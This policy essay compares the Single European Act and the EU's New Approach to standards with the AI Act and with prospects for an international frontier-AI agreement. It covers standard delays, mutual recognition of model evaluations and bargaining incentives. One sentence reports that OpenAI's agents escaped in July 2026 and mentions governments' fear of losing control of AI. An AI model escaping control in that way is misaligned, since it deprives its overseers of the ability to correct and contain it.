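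The Community still needed common laws for dangerous goods, but its old method of writing them almost guaranteed delay because each law contained the full technical specification. For a teddy bear, ministers would have had to agree unanimously on how hard an inspector should pull at the eyes and what size of loose part was too small. If the test later proved inadequate, they might have to negotiate again. The Commission proposed detailed toy laws in 1980, but the Council did not adopt them.

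In May 1985, a month before the White Paper, the Council endorsed what the Commission called the New Approach. It built on a 1973 law on electrical equipment that had avoided the same problem. Cockfield included the New Approach in his programme. It applies to a teddy bear as follows.

1. The Council passes a law that contains only essential requirements. Under the 1988 toy safety directive, the parts of a toy for children under three must be too large to swallow or inhale.
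2. The Commission asks a European standards body to write the detail. For toys this is CEN, whose members are the national standards institutes. Its standard EN 71 has a tester pull on the bear's eye with a force of up to 90 newtons, roughly the weight of nine kilograms, for ten seconds. If the eye comes off, the tester drops it into a cylinder 31.7 millimetres wide. An eye that fits completely inside fails.
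3. The Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the Community's legal gazette. Authorities in every member state must then presume that a bear that meets the standard also meets the law.
4. The manufacturer declares that the bear complies, attaches the CE mark and sells it throughout the Community. A manufacturer with a different design may ignore the standard, but must have an independent body examine a sample.
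5. A government that finds the bear dangerous anyway can take it off the market. It must tell the Commission, which decides whether the ban was justified.

The Commission rewrote its toy proposal in this form in 1986, and the Council adopted it in May 1988. The new drafting spared the Council disputes over technical details such as the width of the cylinder, which CEN could change without asking ministers. How much the drafting sped up adoption is unclear, because by then ministers could also vote by qualified majority.

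The disputes moved to the standards committees, where companies supply many of the experts. This hardly matters for the size of the cylinder used to test toys for choking hazards, because a child's throat is the same size in Lisbon and Copenhagen. It matters more when a technical choice is also a political one, such as how often a hiring program may wrongly reject people from one ethnic group.

### The same technique in the AI Act

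The EU now regulates hiring software, among other things, in this way. The AI Act is based mainly on Article 114 of the current EU treaty, the renumbered successor to the article that the Single European Act created for majority votes on the internal market. The AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already covers, such as a lift or a toy, or if it has one of the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, law enforcement and the operation of critical infrastructure.

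Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set out what high-risk systems must achieve in risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and security. In its request to the standards bodies, the European Commission calls these "essential requirements", a term from the New Approach.

| Step | Toy | High-risk AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Essential requirement | Parts too large for a small child to swallow or inhale | An "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, among others |
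| Author of the detail | CEN | A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical goods |
| Detail | A pull test and a cylinder of fixed width | Mostly still in draft |
| Reward for following the standard | Presumption of compliance | Presumption of compliance |
| Without the standard | An independent body examines a sample | The provider must show compliance in another way; for some biometric systems an independent body must assess it |

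A standard published by CEN and CENELEC triggers the presumption only once it is referenced in the Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, Commission officials review the substance of each standard against the AI Act before submitting it for reference.

The technique does not yet extend to frontier models. The AI Act's separate chapter on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, also allows harmonised standards. But the Commission had not requested any by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service keeps up to date. The Commission instead points developers to a code of practice. Developers can follow the code to show compliance, but it does not give them the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

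### Late standards and moved deadlines

In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed the deadline. The Commission updated the request in June 2025. Parliament's researchers give the new deadline as August 2025, while slides from the Council of the EU give August 2026. Even by the later date, the CEN and CENELEC committee had finished only one standard.

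Smith, who writes about AI standardisation, gives several reasons for the delay. The committee is among the largest and most diverse Europe has had, and it works by consensus. The harder problem is that the Commission asked for standards in areas with "no existing state of the art". Toy makers had been testing toys for years before CEN wrote down a common method, but nobody has comparable experience in measuring whether human oversight of an AI system works. The committee therefore has to do some of the research as well as the drafting.

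In October 2025 the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures. According to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be available by the last quarter of 2026. This is a sensible way to speed up a large committee, but it leaves more of the decisions to fewer people.

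The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of companies, meaning their procedures for developing, documenting and maintaining AI systems. A company with excellent procedures can still make an inaccurate product, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's effect in claiming that "This standard changes everything." The standard gained its legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision on it, according to Digital Policy Alert. Parliament's researchers found that the other standards were still in development that month.

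There was a similar delay with construction products. The Community passed a New Approach law on them in 1988, but the first harmonised standard under it, for cement, came only in 2000. Builders could keep using national standards in the meantime, whereas providers of high-risk AI systems had few established ones to use.

The EU responded by moving the dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, six days before the main duties for Annex III systems were due to apply. It postponed those duties by sixteen months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI inside regulated products moved by a year, to 2 August 2028. The EU's two main reasons, given in the preamble, were that the standards were late and that national governments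 had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

Most of the AI Act's other rules applied from 2 August 2026 as planned. The Omnibus also added bans, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or fake intimate images of real people without their consent. It took machinery out of the main high-risk regime and left the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the separate law on machines.

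The extra sixteen months also allow more high-risk systems to be exempt from the new requirements. Under a grace period that the Omnibus clarified, a company that has lawfully sold one unit of such a system before the relevant date can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) dismisses the changes as mostly cosmetic, arguing that the AI Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. That criticism is fair if the requirements are the problem, but if the problem is the missing standards, the committee needed the extra time. However, the new dates do not oblige it to finish. The Omnibus says only that the Commission should have the supporting measures in place "in due time".

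The 1992 deadline in Article 8A bound the Community's institutions, which controlled most of the work, and had no automatic effect on anyone else. The AI Act's deadline, by contrast, would have bound companies automatically, even if the standards bodies hadn't finished their work. Legislators could hardly enforce duties that companies had no agreed way to meet, so they moved the deadline, even though it was firmer than the one in Article 8A. A frontier AI treaty that required developers to pass tests by a certain date, before anyone had designed the tests, would risk the same delay.

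Who sits on the committees also matters. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness in the development of the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The New Approach relies on treating the detail as technical, which becomes hard to defend when the detail determines how much bias or error the public has to accept.

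### Could governments accept each other's AI tests?

A developer that sells a frontier model in thirty countries might one day face thirty sets of safety tests. Mutual recognition would spare it most of them. These tests, called model evaluations, are structured attempts to find out what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help a novice make a pathogen or break into a company's network.

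A government could accept another government's decision, so that a model cleared in London would also be cleared in Tokyo. This is the *Cassis* principle, and it suits frontier AI badly, because the Court let states refuse each other's goods on grounds of serious danger. Accepting only the other government's measurements would require much less trust. Japan would then rely on the British finding about what the model can do, but decide for itself whether that was too dangerous.

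Governments have already done something like it on a small scale. In late 2024, the British and American AI institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published joint reports. Neither institute could stop a release, so neither had to accept a decision based on the other's work.

The Medical Device Single Audit Program is a more developed example. Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States run the program, which began as a pilot in 2014 and became fully operational in 2017. Previously, a maker of heart valves could expect separate, largely overlapping inspections for each of these markets, but now one audit can serve all five.

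The manufacturer hires an auditing organisation that the regulators have approved. The auditors check its factory and procedures against ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management, and against the requirements of each country where the manufacturer sells. They grade any failings on a common scale from one to five and send the report to the participating regulators. If they find fraud or a threat to public health, they must alert the regulators within five working days. They return every year and repeat the full audit in the third year.

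Each regulator then uses the report in its own way. Canada has required a certificate from the programme since 2019 for all but the lowest-risk devices. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the reports in place of its routine inspections, but can send its own inspectors when it suspects a problem. Every country can still refuse a device, and none has had to change its law to match the others.

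An AI version could look similar. Governments would approve a group of evaluators, agree on a core set of tests, and let each country add its own. A developer would go through the tests once, and every participating government would get the results and decide what to do about them. Governments might start by sharing audits of how developers manage risk, which they could do well before they agree on how to measure whether a model is dangerous. The medical programme audits a company's procedures and does not test its devices, and the only finished AI Act standard also concerns procedures.

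### Where recognition breaks down

The medical programme removed duplicate inspections that five national laws already required. Frontier AI has little such duplication. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but does not generally require a government test before release, and most countries require no evaluation at all. Until several governments require evaluations, mutual recognition would save developers little, and it cannot create those requirements.

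Results from different testers would have to be comparable. Two testers can put identical questions to the same model and get different scores if one allows it more attempts, gives it better tools or spends longer finding the right instructions. They may also be testing different things, since a model, unlike a toy bear, can change after its release. Its developer can alter the safeguards after a test or release an updated version within weeks. A shared report would need an expiry date and a record of the exact version, the safeguards in place and the effort spent on testing.

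Even allies take longer to trust each other's inspections than to agree on how to inspect. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to accept each other's inspections of medicine factories. The arrangement stalled and did not cover the whole EU until July 2019, after American and European officials had examined one another's inspectorates country by country. Both sides had decades of experience inspecting such factories. The government institutes that test AI models are about three years old, and much of what they look for, such as whether a model can help with weapons or hacking, is information that governments hesitate to share with friends, let alone rivals.

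The worst danger is a lax tester. When approval in one place opens every market, companies have a reason to seek out the most lenient tester, and testers paid by the applicant have a reason to be lenient. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that the company Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. About 300,000 women around the world had received its implants. A German certification body, TÜV Rheinland, had approved the company's quality system, which allowed the company to sell its implants throughout the EU. TÜV Rheinland's auditors had visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, without noticing the industrial silicone.

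The five regulators in the medical programme guard against this by supervising the auditors together. They assess each auditing organisation, see its reports and can withdraw its approval, so a weak auditor cannot rely on one friendly government to protect it. An AI scheme would need at least as much joint supervision, because a model with a dangerous ability can harm people in countries that never approved it, whereas a bad implant injures the person who receives it. A developer also cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it.

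## Why governments agreed in 1985, and what states want on AI

The White Paper and the New Approach made the common market easier to agree on, but governments had let a similar list of laws go unused since 1968. By 1985, either governments' aims had changed or some governments had found a way to put pressure on the others. Since the late 1980s, political scientists have argued over which explanation is right. The answer matters for AI because governments have no old treaty on frontier models to complete, so enough of them would have to want a new one.

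### A French turn and a Japanese challenge

France changed its policy most. After its spending of 1981, Mitterrand's government had to devalue the franc three times in under two years. In March 1983 Mitterrand had to choose between leaving the European Monetary System and cutting spending to keep the franc in it, and he chose to stay. According to *Negotiating the Single European Act* (Moravcsik, 1991), the decisive economic argument seems to have been the French treasury's warning that leaving would undermine confidence in the economy and eventually force France into as much austerity as staying.

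Moravcsik, an American political scientist, treats this turn as one of two preconditions for the Act. After it, the British, French and West German governments all favoured freer markets, but their priorities differed. He lists these priorities in a later paper, *A New Statecraft?* (Moravcsik, 1998). French companies wanted looser health rules for food and plants, the British wanted to sell services across borders, and West Germany and its smaller neighbours wanted simpler customs formalities. A single programme could include all of these. His other precondition was a threat by France and West Germany to create a two-track Europe and leave Britain on the slower track.

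Sandholtz and Zysman (1989), in *1992*, start with the decline of the United States' economic lead and the rise of Japan, which forced European governments to reconsider where their countries stood. Their national economic strategies had failed, and the left had changed its mind about markets. In their account, the Commission then took the lead, backed by a coalition of large companies.

In both accounts, therefore, national policies had failed. They differ on whose response to that failure led to the treaty, and the timing favours Moravcsik's account. European companies had worried about Japanese competitors for years, and the Commission had been proposing laws against technical barriers since the 1960s, but the Community's deadlock broke at Fontainebleau fifteen months after France changed course in 1983.

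Moravcsik came to give the Commission more credit for the Act than he had at first. In a later paper, he compared the Act with four other major European negotiations, from the Treaty of Rome to the Maastricht Treaty of the 1990s. He found that the efforts of Community officials were usually redundant or futile, and that the Act was the only exception. Customs checks, bank licences, food rules and value added tax belonged to different ministries, so no national minister had both the knowledge and a reason to combine them. The Commission and some members of the European Parliament had both. Moravcsik still calls their influence secondary, because they made the agreement broader and quicker without changing which countries gained from it.

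The historian Pine, replying to Moravcsik in *European integration*, objects to his choice of cases. Only governments can sign a treaty, so anyone who studies treaty conferences will find that governments matter. Pine also points out that Delors appears on both sides of the argument, because he was Mitterrand's finance minister before he ran the Commission. Moravcsik himself names him among the four people who made the key decisions on France's European policy. If Delors helped to persuade Mitterrand, his influence counts as French national interest while he was a minister and as Commission leadership after he moved to Brussels.

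Pine also asks who actually writes a "national position". Bienek (2020) offers an answer for Britain in *The United Kingdom in the European Community*, a doctoral thesis based on British, French and German files. When the Cabinet Office consulted ministries in October 1985, only the transport department welcomed majority voting. The trade department wanted to keep the veto for insurance, a market that Britain badly wanted to open, because it feared that other countries would outvote Britain and impose restrictive rules. The agriculture ministry worried about animal diseases that Britain had paid heavily to eradicate. Britain had a real interest in the market, but ministers were still deciding what that interest meant while the negotiation was under way.

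### How Italy got its conference

Few of the leaders at Milan in June 1985 were set on a treaty conference. Thatcher wanted to improve the market and foreign policy cooperation through agreements made at the meeting, without amending the Treaty of Rome. Bienek reconstructs the meeting from an informal British record based mainly on the notes of Geoffrey Howe, the foreign secretary. On the first day, Mitterrand and the Danish and Greek leaders sided with Thatcher. Kohl and several others would accept a conference if it had a clear purpose, and only Delors supported one without conditions.

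That night the Italian foreign minister, Giulio Andreotti, apparently realised that Article 236 of the Treaty of Rome allowed a majority of governments to call a conference to amend the treaty, although the amendments would still need unanimity. When Craxi proposed a conference the next day, Thatcher objected that the treaty required leaders to consult the European Parliament first. Craxi answered that Parliament's views were well known, and Delors said that the chair was entitled to call a vote.

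Kohl and Mitterrand had both spoken for years in favour of European union, and the vote meant they could no longer make their support conditional. They voted yes. The British drafted a text in a last attempt to make the conference unnecessary, but the French and German translations took too long, and the Italians had already tabled their own text.

The conclusions of the European Council (1985) record that the president "noted that the required majority" had been obtained. They name the seven delegations in favour but not the three against. *E.E.C. divided over path to efficiency*, an NZPA-Reuter report from the summit, said that the meeting ended in "disarray and rancour" and that the three opponents feared losing their vetoes.

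They could still veto the result. Howe told Thatcher that Britain's position was "fully protected", and she let her officials negotiate while warning them that she might disavow whatever they brought back. Britain therefore risked little by taking part, and staying away would have left the drafting to others. Denmark came closest to blocking the Act. Its parliament rejected the text in January 1986, and the government had to win a referendum before it could sign at the second ceremony, in The Hague.

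A majority could open negotiations on AI in the same way. In December 2016, the UN General Assembly voted 113 to 35 to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons. A treaty followed within seven months, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it. Unlike those states, the governments outvoted at Milan wanted some of what was being negotiated and expected to suffer if the others reached a deal without them, so they kept negotiating.

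### When a threat to go ahead works

Moravcsik's explanation depends on France and West Germany being able to make Britain fear exclusion. Invented numbers can illustrate what that requires. Only their order matters, and zero stands for the status quo.

| Outcome | Britain | France and West Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0 | 0 |
| All sign the treaty | −1 | 5 |
| France and West Germany go ahead without Britain | −3 | 2 |

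Suppose Britain decides whether to sign, and France and West Germany then decide what to do if it refuses. They would go ahead without it, because they get 2 by doing so and 0 otherwise. Britain can foresee this, so it signs and gets −1 rather than refusing and getting −3, even though it would have preferred that nobody had raised the subject.

The outcome changes if France and West Germany would get −1 instead of 2 from going ahead without Britain, perhaps because a European market without London's banks is not worth the trouble of building separate institutions. If Britain refuses, they then do better to drop the plan and take 0. Britain now gets −1 if it accepts and 0 if it refuses, so it refuses. Exclusion would hurt Britain as much as before, but Britain no longer believes that it will happen.

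Sandholtz and Zysman reject game models of the 1992 programme, arguing that leaders could not foresee the alternatives, let alone rank them. That is a good reason to distrust the numbers in such models, but a weaker objection to their reasoning, because British officials did try to work out what France and West Germany would do without Britain.

*The change of tide in political cooperation* (Schneider and Cederman, 1994) models treaty negotiations under uncertainty. An ambitious government wants a far-reaching treaty, while a reluctant one wants a modest treaty and threatens to walk out. Both would prefer either treaty to a walkout, but a "strong" reluctant government has committed itself so firmly at home that it would walk out rather than back down, while a "weak" one is bluffing. The ambitious government cannot tell which type it faces.

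If the ambitious side could tell whether its opponent was strong or weak, the two would always agree, on the modest treaty if the opponent was strong and on the ambitious one if it was weak. Because it can't tell, weak governments have a reason to pretend to be strong. Sometimes the ambitious side wrongly assumes that a strong government is bluffing, and the talks end in a walkout that nobody wanted.

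The same invented numbers show when the ambitious side should hold out. Suppose France and West Germany value the ambitious treaty at 5, a modest one at 3, and carrying on without Britain at 2. If *p* is the chance that Britain would really leave, holding out is worth 5(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 5 − 3*p*. That beats a certain 3 as long as *p* is below two-thirds. If carrying on without Britain is worth −1 instead, holding out is worth only 5 − 6*p*, and they should give way once *p* passes one-third, so the worse their fallback, the less risk they should take.

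Schneider and Cederman also say, following Moravcsik, that Thatcher dropped her opposition to majority voting because France and West Germany threatened to exclude Britain. This seems inconsistent with their model, which assumes that the ambitious side is always worse off going ahead without the reluctant side and so can never credibly threaten to exclude it. The explanation and the model are compatible only if France and West Germany were prepared to risk a British walkout, rather than planning to push Britain out.

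The best evidence that they would have gone ahead without Britain comes from 1978, when France and West Germany were setting up the European Monetary System. The British prime minister, James Callaghan, later wrote that there "seemed little doubt" they would do it without him. They did, and Britain stayed out of the part that tied exchange rates together. The evidence from 1985 is more mixed. Bienek found that British officials feared a private deal between Paris and Bonn, but also that the British kept others guessing. Michael Butler, Britain's ambassador to the Community, advised in October 1985 that "it is in our interests to maintain uncertainty about our intentions".

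The −1 for Britain may also be wrong. Thatcher wanted the internal market, and in her memoirs she described majority voting as "the price" of making it work. If the whole package was worth even slightly more to her than the status quo, Britain would have signed without any threat. In that case, fear of isolation better explains her concessions on particular clauses than her decision to sign. For instance, Kohl had told her that he opposed any mention of monetary union in the treaty. He changed his mind at the Luxembourg summit in December, and she accepted a mention rather than stand alone.

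### Paying the countries that expected to lose

The poorer members worried instead that if trade barriers fell, their factories might close while industry gathered in the richer regions. Greece pressed for a large transfer of money during the negotiations. It got a chapter in the Act on "economic and social cohesion", with a promise to reduce the gap between regions but no specific sum.

Leaders set the sum in February 1988, when they agreed in Brussels to double the structural funds, the Community's grants for poorer areas and for training. The funds were to rise from about 7 billion ECU in 1987 to 14 billion in 1993. (The ECU was the Community's accounting unit, later replaced by the euro.) According to the conclusions of the European Council (1988), regions with an output per head below 75% of the Community average would have priority, and aid to them would double by 1992, a year earlier.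 The Community could pay up to three-quarters of a project's cost in these regions, compared with half elsewhere. Portugal received an extra 100 million ECU a year for its industry, on a separate budget line so that the money could not be merged with other spending.

In Hansard (1988), the record of the British parliament, a speaker in the House of Lords explains that consent to open financial markets "was linked to" this increase. The timing also suggests that the money more likely secured cooperation with the laws that followed the Act than signatures to the Act itself. All twelve governments had signed two years earlier, though some may have done so expecting the increase. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland together had 21 votes in the Council, and 23 were enough to block a law, so they needed only one ally to hold up the programme.

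Payments of this kind are possible when the winners gain enough to share. In 1988 the richer countries expected their banks and manufacturers to profit from the internal market, and they could afford to pass on part of the gain.

### Being left out of an agreement on restraint

A market is worth more to its members than to the countries outside, which is why exclusion could frighten Britain, but an agreement to hold back benefits the countries that stay out. Suppose the United States and its allies agreed not to train models above a certain level of capability until they had passed a set of safety tests. A country outside the agreement could carry on training, attract impatient researchers and investors, and sell a more capable product. It would also benefit if the others' caution prevented accidents. Its government might therefore be glad if the allies went ahead without it.

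These payoffs, again illustrative, are for a country with its own frontier developers. Joining an agreement that everyone keeps is worth 2, because it makes the world safer. Staying out while the others hold back is worth 4. Losing access to advanced chips subtracts 3.

| Policy on chips | Country joins | Country stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone can buy them | 2 | 4 |
| Only members can buy them | 2 | 1 |
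| This country cannot buy them either way | −1 | 1 |

Joining is the better choice only in the second row. In the third row, the penalty is already in force and gives the country no reason to join, because it makes the country equally poorer inside and outside the agreement. The members would have to promise to lift the penalty if the country joined for it to become an incentive.

The members of an AI agreement would also have less reason to go ahead without a holdout. France and West Germany could gain from a smaller market without Britain, but an American government that held its own companies back while China pressed on would probably consider itself worse off than with no agreement. It would not want to go ahead without China, and Beijing would know it. The threat of exclusion that may have worked on Britain would therefore fail, both because exclusion would not hurt China and because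 the members would not carry it out.

Governments have changed these payoffs before. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, barred members from buying those chemicals from non-members and later from selling to them. A country that stayed out to protect its chemical industry would therefore lose customers. Nuclear weapons are a less encouraging case. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and after its first nuclear test in 1974 the main suppliers cut back their nuclear trade with it. India kept its programme anyway, and in 2008 the suppliers made an exception for it at American urging. India has since kept both its weapons and the trade.

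### Chips, markets and models as incentives

Chips are the benefit that members could most plausibly withhold. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced chips used for AI, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them, citing their military uses. Since a few allied governments control the supply, they could in principle reserve it for countries that accept common rules.

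This has worked on a country that depends on buying chips. The Abu Dhabi company G42 removed Chinese equipment from its systems under American pressure before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a more general rule that gave 18 allies nearly unrestricted access to chips, capped sales to most other countries, and let data centre operators exceed the caps if they met security conditions. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, days before companies had to comply. It had been the closest thing to a membership scheme for chips, but its conditions covered security and chip diversion and did not limit what anyone could train.

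China is a harder case. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell it a weakened chip, the H20, in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow a better one, the H200, for 25%. Washington did not demand restraint in training in either case. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, partly because they wanted China to stop depending on American suppliers, so China may not accept limits on its developers in exchange for chips. The offer also becomes less valuable the longer the restrictions last, because China invests more in making its own chips.

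Chips are also an awkward reward for joining an agreement, because a country could sign, take delivery and then use them to break the agreement by training AI models in secret. Renting out computing time in a data centre abroad would be safer, since the host could cut off access, but a great power is unlikely to give a rival that control.

Governments can put pressure on anyone who wants to sell in their markets by setting conditions on access. The EU already does this by requiring developers to follow the AI Act if they offer their models there. But the leading American developers do not offer their services in mainland China, so Beijing and Washington would each lose little if the other closed its market entirely. A sales ban would also not affect a model that a government uses only at home or in its armed forces.

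The third incentive is access to the models themselves. A country without frontier developers could gain a great deal from dependable use of the best systems in its hospitals, schools and software companies. But the offer would have to be better than what it can already download for free, and Chinese developers in particular have released many capable models. All three incentives work better on countries that buy AI than on the countries that build it, which most need restraining.

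### Four sets of aims

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for American dominance of AI, fewer regulations, and exports of American chips and models to allies. It also sought to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that govern AI. The administration objected to other countries having a say in how to handle the dangers of AI models, but it did not deny that the models could be dangerous. The plan told federal agencies to test frontier models for national security risks, including help with biological weapons.

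China says it wants governance through the United Nations and an equal right to develop AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed exclusive groups of countries and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains, a plain reference to the American chip controls. Beijing would see a framework that left those controls in place as confirming the inequality it complains about.

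The EU wants trustworthy AI and a single European market for it. Article 1 of the AI Act lists the market as its first aim and also calls for a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The EU would have to change least if others adopted something like its rules, so it is likely to support a treaty, but other governments may suspect that a treaty it drafted would serve its own interests. Developing countries want computing power, data and skills, as the Group of 77 said at the UN.

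| Government or group | Main stated aim | Likely objection to binding rules on frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Lead in AI and supply its allies | Foreign control over American companies |
| China | Equal access and a central role for the UN | Rules that preserve the American lead |
| European Union | Trustworthy AI in a single market | Rules weaker than its own |
| Developing countries | Capacity and a share of the benefits | Limits on a technology they have yet to acquire |

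In 1985 the same treaty could give the British their services market and the French their food exports. Some of the aims on AI are also compatible. The EU could get its tests and developing countries could get their data centres without either losing anything. The American and Chinese aims conflict, because the United States wants to keep its lead and China wants to end it. The two countries supported each other's UN resolutions on AI in 2024, an American one on safe and trustworthy systems and a Chinese one on capacity-building, but neither resolution was binding or required a country to give up an advantage.

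China and India joined the Montreal Protocol only after its members had agreed in 1990 to set up a fund for developing countries. A similar fund for computing power might bring many governments into an AI agreement. But Europe's structural funds compensated the weaker members, whereas the two leading powers in AI would lose the most from restraint, and no other country could plausibly pay the United States to slow down.

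Sandholtz and Zysman's explanation is even harder to apply to AI. Competition from Japan and the United States, both outside the Community, pushed Europeans together in the 1980s. But the rival that most worries the United States now is China, and any serious agreement on frontier AI would have to include both countries.

### Fear as a common interest

A danger to everyone could take the place of the outside rival. The Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war in October 1962. Within a year, the two enemies had set up a direct line between their capitals and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. In November 1985, while European ministers were still negotiating the Act, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Neither side had come to trust the other or share its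 aims.

Fear of disaster can make joining the better choice even without an offer of chips. In the example above, a country gains 4 by staying out and 2 by joining. Suppose it also believes that its own unrestrained work might cause a disaster worth −20, which the agreement would prevent. If the chance of that disaster is *q*, staying out is worth 4(1 − *q*) − 20*q*, or 4 − 24*q*. Joining is better if *q* exceeds one in twelve, about 8%. If the disaster is worth −100, the threshold falls to roughly 2%. A government that considers catastrophe unlikely could therefore still prefer an agreement if it thinks the catastrophe would be bad enough.

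China and the United States show some signs of fearing the same AI risks. The Chinese government's AI safety framework, revised in September 2025, discusses loss of human control and the misuse of AI to make weapons. American agencies test models for some of the abilities that could lead to these risks. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gave both governments a recent example to discuss.

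But the calculation depends on what a government fears. Belief in the power of AI is a reason to slow down if the government fears that its own models could escape control, but a reason to hurry if it mainly fears that a rival will get there first. American and Chinese officials have expressed both fears, and outsiders cannot tell which would prevail in a crisis. Schneider and Cederman's problem is worse here, because each government has strong reason to hide how worried it is.

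Fear of a weapon also does not make governments keep their promises. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest germ weapons programme in history. A country that joins an AI agreement while its rival cheats gets neither the payoff of 2 for joining nor the 4 for staying out, so the argument from fear works only if each side can check on the other.

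The Single European Act is most useful as a precedent where a government would gain little by cheating. Neither the United States nor China benefits if a commercial model helps a terrorist group make a pathogen, and neither would lose much of its position in the AI race under a rule requiring developers to test for that ability and block it. Both would lose a great deal under a limit on the most capable models, and the case for such a limit would depend on how likely their leaders think a disaster is.

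## What industry wanted then, and what AI developers want now

Governments agreed in 1985 to create a single market, but companies would have to invest in it. Some of the largest had been lobbying for it since 1983 because they wanted lower costs. AI developers have a similar reason to want common rules. Several have also asked governments to limit how fast they can develop their products, which is unusual for an industry.

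### The companies that wanted one market

For most of the Community's history, big business had paid it little attention. Jean Monnet, who devised the first European community, thought the heads of large companies were too nationalistic and left them off his campaign committee. The companies expected more from world trade talks than from the Community. Cowles (1995) concludes in *The 'Business' of Agenda-Setting in the European Union* that the common market was built without their help, and that they became interested only in the 1970s, when the Commission and the Court began to affect their profits.

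By then foreign rivals could supply European customers with good products more cheaply than some European multinationals could. These multinationals, unlike their American competitors, ran a self-contained subsidiary in each country, with its own research laboratory, partly because each country had its own rules. Merging the subsidiaries would mean closing factories and laying off workers, which governments would resist, and it would save little while each country still required a different product. Company officials concluded that "getting a grip on the cost structure is a political issue".

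In 1983 Pehr Gyllenhammar, the head of the Swedish carmaker Volvo, brought together chief executives as the European Round Table of Industrialists. Étienne Davignon, the commissioner for industry, encouraged them. In *Big Business and the European Agenda*, Richardson (2000), who later ran the Round Table's office, writes that Davignon and a colleague had kept asking, "Who do we talk to when we want to talk to European industry?" By his account, the Round Table thought that Europe's economy was about as large as America's and its science roughly comparable, but that bad policies and fragmentation held Europe back.

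The Round Table's members had unusual access to governments. They met the French president's closest aides in their offices and homes, and Wisse Dekker, the head of Philips, wrote to heads of government before each European Council. Cockfield's White Paper resembled Dekker's plan for a single market by 1990, which covered border formalities, public contracts, technical standards and taxes.

### Who set the agenda

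Cowles writes that when Mitterrand decided in September 1983 to relaunch the Community with an industrial initiative, his agenda "largely had been set for him by the ERT", the European Round Table of Industrialists. Delors later said of the 1992 programme that Europe's multinationals "made a lot of it happen".

Moravcsik argues that governments played the decisive part. In accounts like his, companies influence what their own government wants, and governments then bargain with one another. Cowles gives business more credit. A common objection is that business groups had wanted an integrated market since the 1950s, so anyone who credits them must explain why governments suddenly listened. She answers that the largest companies had not asked for one before the 1980s.

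That answers the objection, but the dates still limit her claim. Mitterrand had already made his most important choice, to keep the franc in the European Monetary System, in March 1983. The Round Table may have influenced what he did with his new policy, but it is unlikely to have caused the change. The meetings with his aides are also better evidence of access than of influence, and Delors had good reason to flatter allies whose support he still needed.

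The Round Table had least to do with the treaty itself. Its members stayed out of the negotiations because they cared little about the powers of the European Parliament. Before the Luxembourg summit of December 1985, Dekker organised a telex to the leaders from over thirty chief executives. They urged a decision and said that even a clear refusal would help, because it would end the uncertainty that was holding up investment. Cowles finds no evidence that the telex affected the result. When governments delayed the programme in 1986, the Round Table sent executives to warn them that industry might invest elsewhere.

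The companies therefore mattered most before the treaty conference, when they helped write the list of reforms, and after it, when they pressed governments to carry the reforms out. But that pressure was uneven. Richardson recalls that outsiders wondered whether the Round Table was "dead in the water" before its members relaunched it in 1988.

### One rule is cheaper than twelve

A hypothetical example shows why an exporter would want a common rule. Suppose that redesigning and testing a washing machine to meet one country's rules costs 2 million, however many machines the firm sells. A firm that sells 50,000 machines in each of twelve countries with different rules pays 24 million, or 40 per machine. An American competitor that also sells 600,000 machines, but under a single set of rules, pays 2 million, or just over 3 per machine.

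The Community could replace the national rules with a lenient common rule that costs 2 million to meet or a strict one that costs 8 million.

| Rules in force | Cost to a firm selling in twelve countries | Cost to a firm selling only at home |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve national rules | 24 million | 2 million |
| One lenient common rule | 2 million | 2 million |
| One strict common rule | 8 million | 8 million |

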